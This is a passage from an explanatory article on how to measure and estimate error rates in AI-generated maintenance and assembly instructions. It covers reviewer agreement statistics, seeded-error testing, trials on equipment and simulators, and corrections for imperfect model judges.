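- the order of the steps

The best set-up averaged 3.3. But an instruction with the worst mark for freedom from error and full marks on the other five criteria would average 3.5, and it could still tell the worker to do something dangerous. Such averages are more useful for comparing inputs. For example, the average rose from 2.4 when the model was given a plain list of quantities to 2.9 when it was given a parts list arranged by sub-assembly. Herbort and colleagues do not identify the raters. They conclude that an employee would have to review and refine every instruction.

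Layout and content need separate marks, because a single mark for quality could give poor instructions credit for their layout. Diedrich and colleagues had GPT-4o write step-by-step instructions for 22 sub-tasks on two machine tools. The model reproduced detailed templates, but the content was inadequate. Two machines and one older model are too few to establish a failure rate, but the result agrees with the finding that models learn the format of a procedure long before they reliably get its content right.

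A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how serious an error is. In the life cycle assessment study, reviewers recorded whether each answer contained any inaccurate or misleading information, so one slip in a good answer was enough for a yes. They marked 37.2% of answers yes, ranging from 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. During a trial run, reviewers explained that they might call an accurate answer misleading because of its explanation or formatting, so 37.2% is not the share of answers with a factual error. Donaldson and colleagues put that share at "around one in five" in their discussion, without explaining how they arrived at the figure.

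### Independent review and adjudication

Two people should check each guide without seeing each other's notes. A second reviewer who sees the first one's marks may agree too readily, and their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right.

Donaldson and colleagues had 17 practitioners complete 168 reviews of answers to 22 tasks. They could not measure agreement between reviewers because only a few answers received more than one review, and some received none. They used the standard error of each model's ratings across all tasks as a substitute. That figure also reflects differences in a model's performance between tasks, so a model that does well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones will have widely spread ratings even if the reviewers agree perfectly.

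Experts can also legitimately disagree about the emissions from bioenergy. Published estimates range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes and assumes about the soil. A disagreement about a pump torque is easier to settle because the manufacturer specifies the value.

Chen and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 as evidence that their raters were reliable. This measure is different from Krippendorff's alpha. For k raters, it is

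Cronbach's alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of each rater's variance ÷ variance of their summed scores)

Cronbach's alpha shows whether ratings rise and fall together. If one reviewer gives three guides 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, alpha is a perfect 1 even though the reviewers never give the same score. If the pass mark is 2, they also disagree about whether the first guide passes. A Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 is therefore good evidence that the ratings were consistent, but it doesn't show that the raters reached the same verdicts. For decisions about releasing a guide, Krippendorff's alpha on the pass or fail verdicts is more informative. Experts won't necessarily agree more than the trained lay annotators who judged everyday procedures.

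In the chiller study, hallucinations fell by 31.2% when the system re-ranked the retrieved passages before answering. This is a relative change, so it could mean a drop from 50% to about 34% or from 10% to about 7%. The extra step also made responses about 28% slower.

Adjudication turns two sets of notes into one list of confirmed errors. In the GE Vernova exam, the graders recorded a reason whenever they marked an answer "no" or "partially" on a criterion. Lukens and Ali later used these reasons to audit contradictory results, and everyone agreed on the final scores. Under the written criteria, the graders judged whether an answer was specific, physically sound, and free of contradictions and hallucinations. For maintenance recommendations, they also had to consider whether a person could follow the instructions and whether the instructions created a safety risk.

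The researchers calculated the scores twice, first counting "partially" as a no and then as a yes. On the general maintenance exam, this put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 5% or 8% and Bard's at 4% or 10%. Reporting both figures is a good way to show how much the rate depends on borderline cases. But "partially" shouldn't be the final verdict on a torque value because, as Lukens and Ali point out, many questions about physical systems have only right or wrong answers.

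Reviewers who discuss a disagreement can end up agreeing because the more senior person prevails, so it is safer to have a third person decide each dispute from the manual or the cited document and note the page. The organiser should also keep the original verdicts, because agreement has to be measured from the verdicts reviewers gave before talking to each other.

Even an objective measure can go wrong on paper. In the life cycle assessment study, reviewers drew coloured boxes around the citations to mark each as correct and relevant, nonexistent, irrelevant or inaccessible. The researchers report that some models invented up to 40% of their citations. But the printed formula for the hallucination rate is

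h = x / N

where x is the number of correct citations and N is the number given. A model with nine correct citations out of ten would have a "hallucination rate" of 90%. Donaldson and colleagues treat the models with no invented citations as the best, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the results. Anyone who reuses the formula should count the invented citations.

Reviewers marked no citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models as invented. The researchers rightly do not conclude that these models never invent citations, but they put the rates below roughly 10%, reasoning that detecting a rate of H takes at least 1/H citations. However, 1/H citations are too few to rule out a rate of H. For example, a model that invents 10% of its citations still has a 35% chance of giving ten real ones in a row.

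### The cost of expert time

If one expert takes 45 minutes to review a pump guide, having two experts review each of 200 guides takes 300 hours, not counting the time needed to resolve their disagreements. A model judge can grade thousands of short procedures for a few dollars, so evaluators are strongly tempted to leave the experts out.

Lukens, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots*, built a maintenance system that responds to a sensor warning with ten steps for finding the fault. A second model, which was given the true fault, judged whether each step would reveal it. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, report that expert validation in that earlier work was "prohibitively time and resource intensive". Because performance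 was hard to measure, they did not try further improvements, such as giving the system the technical manuals.

Their next study used a test with known answers. A model wrote imaginary reports from truck drivers, each based on one of 224 malfunctions in an army manual, so a program could check whether the system identified the right malfunction. This approach works when the task is to choose from a list, but a repair procedure can be right or wrong in many more ways, so someone still has to judge it.

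The life cycle assessment study also ran out of reviewers, although Donaldson and colleagues had chosen questions with short answers partly because long ones would have put reviewers off. They note that the number of reviews can grow only as fast as the number of experts, while a model's output is limited mainly by computing power.

The easiest way to save experts' time is to have software do the checks it does well. The NASA experts found their list of questions tiring; it had 34 according to the paper's text, or 31 according to its appendix. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating part of the search for false citations, nonexistent tables and wrong notation, and leaving experts to judge things like technical explanations and missed main points. For the pump guide, software can look up the ISO number, search for the clamp and convert the torque before the reviewers start.

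The software should label its findings precisely. A reviewer who sees a green tick beside "section 6.4" may assume that someone has confirmed the claim about the gasket. The label "Section exists, content not checked" would avoid this.

A company can also save time by assigning a second reviewer to only some guides. Guides for dangerous work should always have two reviewers, and a random selection of the others is enough to estimate how much a single reviewer misses. Using a model judge to decide which guides skip review altogether is riskier, because some faulty guides will pass. If a company does this, experts should still check a random sample of the guides that the judge passes.

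### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

Reviewers can be tested with seeded errors, which someone plants in a text on purpose. The share of these errors that a reviewer finds is a direct measure of the reviewer's sensitivity. The NASA study could not measure sensitivity directly because nobody knew how many invented details the answers contained.

To test reviewers, an organiser could plant ten errors of different types in a correct pump procedure, such as removing the step that releases pressure, changing a unit, swapping two steps whose order matters, or citing a real section that does not support the claim. The organiser logs the changes and takes no part in the review. Reviewers receive the altered procedure among ordinary guides, without being told which it is. Afterwards the organiser destroys the altered copy or marks it clearly, because a planted error is as dangerous as a real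 one if it reaches the workshop.

Because the rest of the text is correct, the test also shows how often a reviewer raises a false alarm.

A reviewer who finds 7 of the 10 planted errors has a measured sensitivity of 70%. If the same reviewer then finds 14 real errors in a set of ordinary guides, the estimated number of real errors is

14 × 10 ÷ 7 = 20

so about six remain. The estimate is rough, because finding 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true sensitivity of anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planting more errors narrows the range, and spreading them over several guides keeps each text believable.

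The planted errors also have to be about as hard to find as real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a torque of 12,000 N·m, so including errors like that would make reviewers seem better than they are. The best planted errors are modeled on real mistakes from AI-written guides, especially those that an earlier review missed and that were discovered on the job.

Results should be reported separately for each type of error. An overall sensitivity of 70% could mean that a reviewer found all seven wrong values and missing steps but none of the three false references. The overall figure would not show that this reviewer needs a better checklist or a colleague who checks sources.

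### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two independent reviews provide another estimate without any planted errors. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 confirmed errors in a long maintenance guide and reviewer B finds 10, of which 8 are the same. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors. The estimated total is

A's errors × B's errors ÷ shared errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

so about one error remains unseen.

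The 12 errors A found serve as a test of B, who found 8 of them, or two-thirds. If B also found two-thirds of all the errors in the guide, then the 10 errors B found are two-thirds of the total, which makes the total 15. Starting with B's list gives the same result, because A found 8 of B's 10 errors, or 80%, and 12 is 80% of 15. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

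With numbers this small, one error noticeably changes the estimate. If the reviewers had shared 7 errors instead of 8, the estimate would be about 17, with two of them found by neither reviewer. If they had shared none, the formula would give no estimate. Adjudication has to come before the calculation, because a false alarm by one reviewer raises that person's count but not the overlap, which inflates the estimate. Someone also has to decide whether "wrong torque" and "unit should be N·m" describe the same error.

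The greater danger is that the estimate will be too low. The formula assumes that an error A has missed is no harder for B to find than one A has found. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. The table shows what happens in three imaginary guides, using average results:

| Errors in the guide | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
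| 15, all equally easy to find | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 15, plus 5 that neither reviewer can find | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 easy errors that each finds 90% of the time and 10 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time | 11 | 11 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

The first two guides produce identical results, so a reader could not tell them apart from the reviewers' notes. In the third, nearly all the errors that both reviewers found are easy ones. Because the reviewers agree often, both look more thorough than they are, and the formula applies this inflated estimate of their thoroughness to the hard errors as well.

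Two good reviewers could both miss several of the errors in the pump guide. If neither opens section 6.4, neither will catch the false attribution. If both trained in a workshop that reuses gaskets, the gasket step will look normal to them. The free readings at NASA suggest that this is a realistic problem. Two of those experts might have agreed closely about misread papers and missing points while both overlooked the invented citations, and the formula would then have indicated that few errors remained.

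Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds makes shared blind spots less likely, but both must check the whole guide. If one concentrates on values and the other on references, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. With only 2 errors in common, the counts of 12 and 10 would imply a total of 60. When both reviewers have checked the whole guide, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum and to plant some hard-to-find errors to check it.

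Neither method detects an error that isn't visible in the text, such as any harm from warming the pump cover. Someone would have to calculate the effect or try the step on a real pump.

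## Testing instructions by carrying them out

An expert who reads an instruction to warm a pump cover to 60 °C may not know whether the bolts will stay tight as the cover cools. Someone who carries out the step can check the bolts afterwards. Trials also expose problems that no document records, such as a pipe that leaves no room for the torque wrench.

### Three levels of trial

The simplest trial is a talk-through at the equipment. A technician stands at the pump with the guide, points to each part and tool as the guide mentions it, and explains each action without performing it. HPOG (2021), an oil and gas industry group, calls this method "walk-through talk-through" in its guidance on procedures. The guidance also contrasts work as people imagine it with work as they actually do it.

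A simulator, which can be a computer program or a replica control room, applies the steps to a model of the machine. A dangerous step hurts nobody, but the simulator can show only the effects its builders included.

In a performance trial, someone from the intended audience does the job on real equipment, using only the guide. If the guide is for apprentices, an apprentice should follow it, because an engineer might fill a gap without noticing. An observer records every question, pause and departure from the text.

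These trials would probably expose different errors in the pump guide:

| Error in the guide | Talk-through at the pump | Simulation | Performance on a safe training pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure release | Yes, if someone asks what is in the pipes | Only if the model includes pressure | No, because the pump holds no pressure |
| Cleaning before the power is off | Yes, if the technician realises the pump could start | Only if the model includes power | No, because the pump has no power |
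| Warming the cover | Raises the question but can't answer it | Only if the model includes heat and bolt load | Perhaps, if someone measures the bolt load afterwards |
| 120 lb·ft | Perhaps, if the workshop's wrench reads in N·m | Only if the model includes the strength of the joint | Perhaps not, because the joint may hold at first |
| The Corvane clamp | Yes, because nobody can find one | Yes, if the model lists the available tools | Yes |
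| Reusing the gasket | No | Only if the model includes gasket wear | Only if the old gasket leaks during the test |
| ISO 94417-2 | No | No | No |

### Desk review before hazardous steps

Making a trial safe can hide an error. If a guide omits the step for releasing pressure, a technician could still follow it to the end unharmed on a training pump with no pressure and no power, and the observer would record a success. A trial on a working pump could injure the technician, so it isn't an acceptable way to find the omission either.

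A reviewer therefore has to check hazardous steps on paper before any trial. For each step, the reviewer should write down what could cause harm (electricity, pressure, heat, or moving or suspended parts), which earlier step removes that danger, and what would happen if that earlier step were missing or wrong. If someone could be injured as a result, the trial should wait until the reviewer has checked the steps against the manual. A supervisor who knows the pump should then watch the trial and have the authority to stop it.

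AI-written guides need this review more than established manuals do. Technicians who have used a manual for years have probably come across many of its errors, but nobody has yet followed a newly generated guide.

### How the military and nuclear plants test procedures

The US military tests technical manuals in two stages, validation and verification. In validation, the contractor that supplies a manual tests its procedures, following an agreed plan and using approved equipment. The contractor needs the government's permission to simulate or substitute any support equipment, and must correct the manual before the government accepts it. In verification, the government does its own testing, usually with the kind of personnel who will use the manual. Until verification is complete, the manual carries a warning that its unverified procedures could cause injury or damage equipment, and that people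 may perform them only as part of verification. A company could put the same warning on an AI-written guide.

A nuclear plant can't stage a real emergency to test an emergency procedure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes two alternatives: a desk review of the procedures and related documents, and a walk-through with an operator. OEI's validation plan for one plant's emergency procedures adds exercises in a simulator. The plan also includes training for the participants, a checklist for each scenario, a questionnaire for the operators and a report on how each discrepancy was resolved. Validation at nuclear plants also covers whether the steps suit the hardware and whether a normal shift has enough people to carry them out, and a procedure with no false statements could still fail on either point.

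The international standard IEC/IEEE 82079-1, *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), applies to instructions for products in general, from a can of paint to an industrial plant. Its quality principles include completeness, correctness and consistency, and it treats reviewing, editing and testing as part of developing instructions. It also has a clause on keeping documentary evidence of the evaluation.

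An annex to the standard distinguishes between checking whether instructions are comprehensive, judging at a desk whether they are likely to be effective, and testing empirically whether they are. The annex is only guidance, but the standard describes empirical methods in its normative part. A company testing the pump guide would still have to decide what counts as success, such as a joint that holds its working pressure for an hour.

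### Running repair programs in software

Software can carry out a procedure if someone has described the equipment and the permitted actions in enough detail. *FORGE* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Luban locks, traditional Chinese puzzles made of interlocking pieces. (This is not the group that planted errors in Chinese national standards.) The benchmark has 4,000 tasks on 26 puzzles. The tested model receives the puzzle's current and target states, records of which parts touch or block each other, and a list of permitted actions such as "remove", "insert" and "rotate". It must return a diagnosis and a rework program, a list of actions that restores the target state. In 27.9% of the tasks nothing is wrong, so the correct program is empty.

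Nobody handles a real puzzle. The software keeps a record of where each part is and checks every action against it. For example, a program can remove a part only if the part is present and nothing blocks it. After each permitted action, the software updates the record. The result for a program with T actions is

valid = F × A₁ × A₂ × … × A_T × G

where F is 1 if the software can read the output, each A is 1 if that action is possible at that point, and G is 1 if the final state matches the target. Any of them is otherwise 0, so a single impossible action makes the whole program invalid. The formula doesn't compare the program with a reference procedure, so any sequence that works is acceptable.

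Wang and colleagues sort the failures into eight categories. One is output that the software can't read. The other seven have counterparts in pump maintenance:

| Failure | How the software recognises it | Counterpart on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The fault or part named is not the real one | Replacing the cover gasket when the shaft seal leaks |
| Omitted dependency | A step that unlocks, clears or restores another part is missing | Lifting the cover without removing its bolts |
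| Invalid action or part | The action is impossible in the current state | Removing the gasket while the cover is still on |
| Wrong parameter | A position, angle or similar value is outside the tolerance | Tightening to 163 N·m |
| Incomplete restoration | The final state differs from the target | Leaving two bolts out |
| Excessive disassembly | The program moves parts that it could have left alone | Removing the motor to reach the cover |
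| Unnecessary repair | The program changes a puzzle that has no fault | Opening a pump that works |

This kind of test is more useful to an editor than a pass or fail verdict, because the software records the first action in a program that could not be carried out. Wang and colleagues do not report how common each failure was.

They also trained a model with 9 billion parameters, called FORGE, on 3,000 of the tasks. They then tested it and 13 other models on the remaining 1,000, which used five puzzles absent from the training data. Some of the results were:

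| Model | Actions and parts matched the reference | Right diagnosis and puzzle restored | Overall score | Model judge's rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 71.5% | 75.9% | 72.75 | 4.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62.9% | 45.5% | 46.44 | 4.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.4% | 36.2% | 30.86 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25.5% | 25.7% | 28.22 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, FORGE's base model | 20.0% | 25.8% | 20.31 | 2.55 |

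The second column of results is closer than the overall score to the share of repairs that worked. The overall score averages six measures, some of which give credit for similarity to the reference program.

Gemini's results are the best argument for carrying out instructions to test them. The model judge rated Gemini's programs almost as highly as FORGE's, but Gemini's restored the puzzle far less often. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the judge saw only 60 tasks and could give credit for a partly correct repair. Even so, the ratings alone would have suggested that the models were nearly equal. Comparing Gemini's steps with the reference would also have been misleading. Its actions and parts matched in 63% of the faulty cases, but it made the right diagnosis and restored the puzzle in only about 45%. Some programs must have had the right steps but a wrong diagnosis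 or wrong details.

FORGE's lead over the other models is weaker evidence for its design, because FORGE was trained on 3,000 similar tasks and the others were not. Ordinary training on those tasks raised the base model's overall score from 20.31 to 67.53, and the two techniques Wang and colleagues introduced added only about five more points.

Three experts rated every model's programs for the same 60 tasks, using the judge's scale. Models with higher automatic scores generally received higher expert ratings. This supports the ranking of the models, but because the comparison uses averages, it doesn't show whether an expert would notice that a particular program fails. Wang and colleagues give no figure for how closely the experts agreed.

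The software does not model forces, friction or wear, so a wooden piece recorded as free to move could still jam when someone tries to move it. Wang and colleagues note that physical execution would need further models of the actions.

### Adding physics to the simulation

*Prompt2Craft* (Isume, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2025) included some physics. The researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini a photograph of an object, such as a chair or a truck, and had it design a simple version from 41 types of blocks and cylinders. The model also got one working example for each of the eight kinds of object. It produced a list of parts, positions and connections, which is closer to an assembly plan than to written instructions.

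Each design had to pass three checks in turn. The first checked for missing or invalid entries. The second placed the parts in a virtual space and checked for collisions or disconnected pieces. The third tested the object's function in a physics simulation. For example, a truck had to roll at least one metre without veering, and a table had to stay within one centimetre of its position under a load.

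Of 800 first designs, 507 (63.4%) passed all three checks. The format check rejected 58, the collision check 200 and the physics simulation 35. Without the simulation, 542 designs would have been accepted, about 6% of which did not work. Typical faults at this stage were scooter wheels that did not touch the ground and wheels out of line with their axles.

Isume and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. When they told the model what had gone wrong in the format or collision check and let it try once more, the success rate rose to 75.7%. Allowing another attempt for designs that failed in the simulation, again with an explanation, brought it to 77.1%. Repeating the original request up to two times, with no explanation, produced a higher success rate, 85.0%.

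This doesn't show that feedback is useless, because a design that collided with itself got two more attempts under the plain method but only one with feedback. Isume and colleagues point this out and also suspect that the model stayed too close to its first design after seeing it again.

Another problem is that repeated attempts select for designs that pass the test, whether or not it measures the right thing. The hammer test, for example, moved the hammer straight down onto a peg, and several hammers passed with the head halfway along the handle, which would make them awkward to swing. If a company keeps regenerating a pump guide until it passes a simulation, a person should check the final version against something the simulation did not cover.

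The simulator also treated every part as a rigid body with the same mass. A gasket works by being squeezed, so such a simulation couldn't show whether 163 N·m would crush it. Nobody built the objects, so the 85% success rate applies only to the simulator.

### Blind users following AI-rewritten instructions

When people test instructions by following them, the result also depends on the reader and on how the text reaches them. In *Lost in Instructions*, Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) watched seven blind people work on four household products. The participants had to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and set and troubleshoot a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They could use the makers' manuals and their usual AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Be-My-AI, an app that describes photographs. The time limit was roughly four times as long as six sighted members of the research team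 had needed using only the manuals. None of the tasks was physically dangerous.

Only one person finished any task within the limit and without help. The researchers also counted the share of steps that each person completed correctly without help:

| Task | Average step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ring light | 48% |
| Desk organiser | 11% |
| Timer, setting | 11% |
| Timer, troubleshooting | 0% |
| Alarm clock, setting | 0% |
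| Alarm clock, troubleshooting | 0% |

These figures depend on a strict rule, under which one error makes all later steps count as wrong. If each of n steps has the same independent chance p of being right, the expected score is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) ÷ n

With six steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, the expected score is only 49%. The rule is reasonable for judging whether a person can finish a job, since a misplaced panel can block everything after it, but a score of 48% doesn't mean half the instructions were wrong. All seven people scored zero on setting the alarm clock, which means each went wrong or needed help at the first step, so the score gives no information about the other five.

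For a pump guide, it would be better to record both how far the technician gets before the first failure and how the later steps go. To test those later steps, the supervisor can put the pump into the state it should be in after the failed step and let the technician continue.

Some failures came from the manuals rather than from false instructions. The ring light's manual was a web page with pop-up advertisements. Accidental clicks on them took people away from the text, and several then skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. The timer's manual was a PDF that screen readers read out in a scrambled order, with English and Spanish mixed together. Five people resorted to photographing it on a laptop screen. The manuals for the two electronic devices contained no troubleshooting advice, so the AI tools had little to work from on those tasks.

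The AI tools caused many of the problems. Reddy and colleagues classified 64% of the tools' responses as containing hallucinations, including a locking mechanism on the desk organiser and an AM/PM slider on the clock, neither of which existed. Their definition is broad and includes answers about the wrong step. The tools also gave accurate instructions that the reader couldn't use. Even when people said they were blind, about 80% of responses relied on colours, printed labels or figures.

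When people asked for help, the experimenter described each part by touch, gave one action at a time and explained how to confirm the result. People made nearly 80% fewer requests for further clarification than with the AI tools. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the AI's instructions rather than the tasks, although a human helper in the room has other advantages over an app.

When a trial fails, the observer should find out why before anyone edits the guide. The observer should save the exact words that the person followed and compare them with the manual and the machine. The fault may be a false instruction, a true one that this reader can't use, a problem with the page or screen, or a slip by the reader. Only false instructions count towards the guide's rate of false statements, but a true instruction that the reader can't use may need correcting just as urgently.

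### What a successful trial can miss

Only one person, a former carpenter, finished a task. He completed the ring light and 75% of the steps for the desk organiser, where everyone else scored zero. Reddy and colleagues say his experience let him make up for inadequate instructions. He scored zero on the timer and the clock, where carpentry was no help, while three of the others each got one step right in setting the timer.

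A skilled technician could fill in a missing step in the pump guide in the same way. Someone who always releases the pressure before opening a pump may do so without noticing that the guide omits this step, and the trial would then count a dangerous guide as a success. The observer should therefore compare the technician's actions with the guide and treat any action it doesn't mention as a possible omission. Choosing less experienced people from the intended audience also helps, provided that the desk review has already covered the hazards.

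Some damage appears only after the trial has ended. A joint tightened to 163 N·m might pass a leak test but fail months later because the extra load stretched the bolts or crushed the gasket. Measuring the bolts, inspecting the gasket and repeating the leak test after the pump has heated and cooled several times would catch some of this damage. Where these checks would miss it, the manufacturer's specified torque is better evidence of the correct value than a successful trial.

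The result of a trial also depends partly on luck. A reused gasket may seal on one pump and leak on the next. A guide that fails one time in five will pass three trials in a row about half the time.

A trial covers only the equipment and conditions the testers chose. The guide may work on a small pump with dry threads and fail on a larger model in the same series, or on the same pump with oiled threads. The annex to the IEC/IEEE standard includes guidance on applying one evaluation to similar instructions. To do this for pumps, someone would first have to list how the models differ and retest any step that a difference affects. The record of each trial should include the model, serial number, edition of the manual and condition of the parts, so that a technician with a different pump can tell whether the result applies.

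## Turning findings into an error rate

A trial, a review or a program produces a list of errors. Turning that list into a rate requires deciding what to count, what to divide by, and how to adjust for missed errors and false alarms. Each choice can change the result more than switching to a better model would.

### What to count

The pump guide has one set of errors but several error rates:

| Unit | Count in the pump guide | Rate |
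|---|---|---|
| Guides with any error | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Written steps with an error | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Required steps that are missing | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Citations that fail an existence or support check | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| False claims, if a program splits the guide into 24 | 5 of 24 | 21% |

The missing pressure release affects only the rates for guides and required steps.

Rates per step look much better than rates per guide. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the share of ten-step guides without an error is

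0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

For 99% of ten-step guides to be free of error, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, since a model that has confused two pumps will probably get several steps wrong in the same guide. If 100 ten-step guides contain 20 wrong steps, the step error rate is 2%, but the number of faulty guides could be anywhere from 2 to 20, depending on how the errors are distributed. Anyone who wants the rate per guide should therefore count faulty guides directly.

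### Why an average can hide a dangerous omission

Suppose ten guides from one model contain 20 minor errors, such as false standard numbers. Ten guides from another model contain five minor errors and one critical error, a missing step for releasing pressure. The averages are 2.0 and 0.6 errors per guide, so the second model looks more than three times better, although only its guides contain an error that could injure someone. Counting a critical error as ten minor ones narrows the gap to 2.0 against 1.5 but leaves the second model ahead. With any fixed weight, a large enough reduction in minor errors can offset a critical error. A report should therefore separately give the share of guides with at least one critical error, here 0 of 10 and 1 of 10.

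What counts as an error can also change how two models compare. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. When the journal, year and authors also had to be right, the shares fell to 54.6% and 19.9%. The first measure is more useful to a technician who only needs to find the document, and the second to someone compiling a reference list.

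### When the model declines to answer

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, so the rate depends on what happens to refusals:

error rate over all requests = wrong answers ÷ all requests

error rate over answers given = wrong answers ÷ (all requests − refusals)

In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first measure (10.2% against 13.0%). It did worse on the second (21.3% against at most 13.4%) because it declined about half the requests.

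A technician using a guide needs the error rate among answered requests, because refusals of other requests don't make that guide safer. A company that sends refused requests to an engineer may care more about the error rate among all requests. How2Score uses neither rate because it counts a refusal as a failure.

The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmarking firm's test of factual recall, has a third denominator:

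hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

One error rate takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that 51% of the model's answers were wrong.

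The published scores of Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, show how much the three rates can differ. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 12% of all the questions wrong. The table compares it with an imaginary cautious model that gets 20% right and 8% wrong and declines the rest.

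| Model | Errors over all requests | Errors over answers given | Artificial Analysis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (estimated) | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 8% | 29% | 10% |

Artificial Analysis' measure helps predict what a model will do when it lacks a fact, such as the torque for an obscure pump, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong overall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates, at 8%. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet that model wrote valid procedures for 92.1% of the everyday tasks in StepBench.

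In a procedure, a model can also decline to give a particular value by writing "see the manual". The simplest solution is to publish how many items were right, wrong and declined, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

The share of guides that a checker flags has two sources: faulty guides that it catches and sound ones that it flags by mistake.

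observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and dividing gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (a different group from the one that swapped judges' reference answers) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the share of correct answers rather than faulty ones, so their "sensitivity" is this article's specificity, and vice versa.

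How2Judge caught 79.6% of faulty procedures and passed 81.4% of sound ones. If it fails 40% of a set of guides, the corrected rate is

(0.40 + 0.814 − 1) ÷ (0.796 + 0.814 − 1) = 0.214 ÷ 0.610 ≈ 35%

As a check, 35 faulty guides out of 100 would produce about 28 correct flags, and the 65 sound ones would produce about 12 false alarms, for a total of 40 flags.

With these error rates, How2Judge overstates the failure rate when fewer than about 48% of procedures are faulty and understates it when more are, so models look more alike than they are. It marked 32% of GPT-5's procedures as failures and about 70% of those by the 7B Olmo 3 model. Correcting for the judge's errors changes these figures to about 22% and 84%, assuming it is equally accurate on both models' procedures.

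### A failure rate below zero

That condition can fail badly. StepEval, the 8B judge built by Rahmani and colleagues, has a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 84.8%. It found critical failures in 7.9% of the procedures by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model they tested. The correction gives

(0.079 + 0.848 − 1) ÷ (0.802 + 0.848 − 1) = −0.073 ÷ 0.650 ≈ −11%

A negative failure rate is impossible. With a specificity of 84.8%, the judge should fail 15.2% of procedures even if every one is sound, but it failed only about half that share.

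Chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge wrongly failed 15 of 99 sound procedures in the validation sample, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 9% to 24%, and that whole range is above 7.9%.

More likely, the validation sample doesn't resemble GPT-5.6 Sol's work. Rahmani and colleagues do not name the model or models that wrote the sample's 200 procedures, but about half of them had a critical failure. Even a sound procedure from a weak model may be vague or oddly ordered, giving a judge more reasons to object. The judge must raise fewer false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

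Without that measurement, the 7.9% could reflect very different true rates. If the judge's false-alarm rate on these procedures is 7% and its sensitivity is still 80%, only about 1% of them are faulty. If its false-alarm rate is 2% and it catches only 40% of the failures because a strong model's mistakes are subtler, about 16% are faulty. Rounding the negative result up to zero would hide this problem.

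Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the same mismatch can reverse a comparison. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, where a minus sign means Qwen appeared to be ahead.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
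|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with the same judge error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Verdicts combined with known answers for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The standard correction made the error worse. It divides by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. J is 0.61 for How2Judge and 0.65 for StepEval, so the correction enlarges such a mistake by roughly half.

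Applying the same correction to both models can give a misleading result even when their J values look similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the differences in J were within the margin of error, yet the correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler therefore uses J to flag possible problems, not to certify a judge as reliable.

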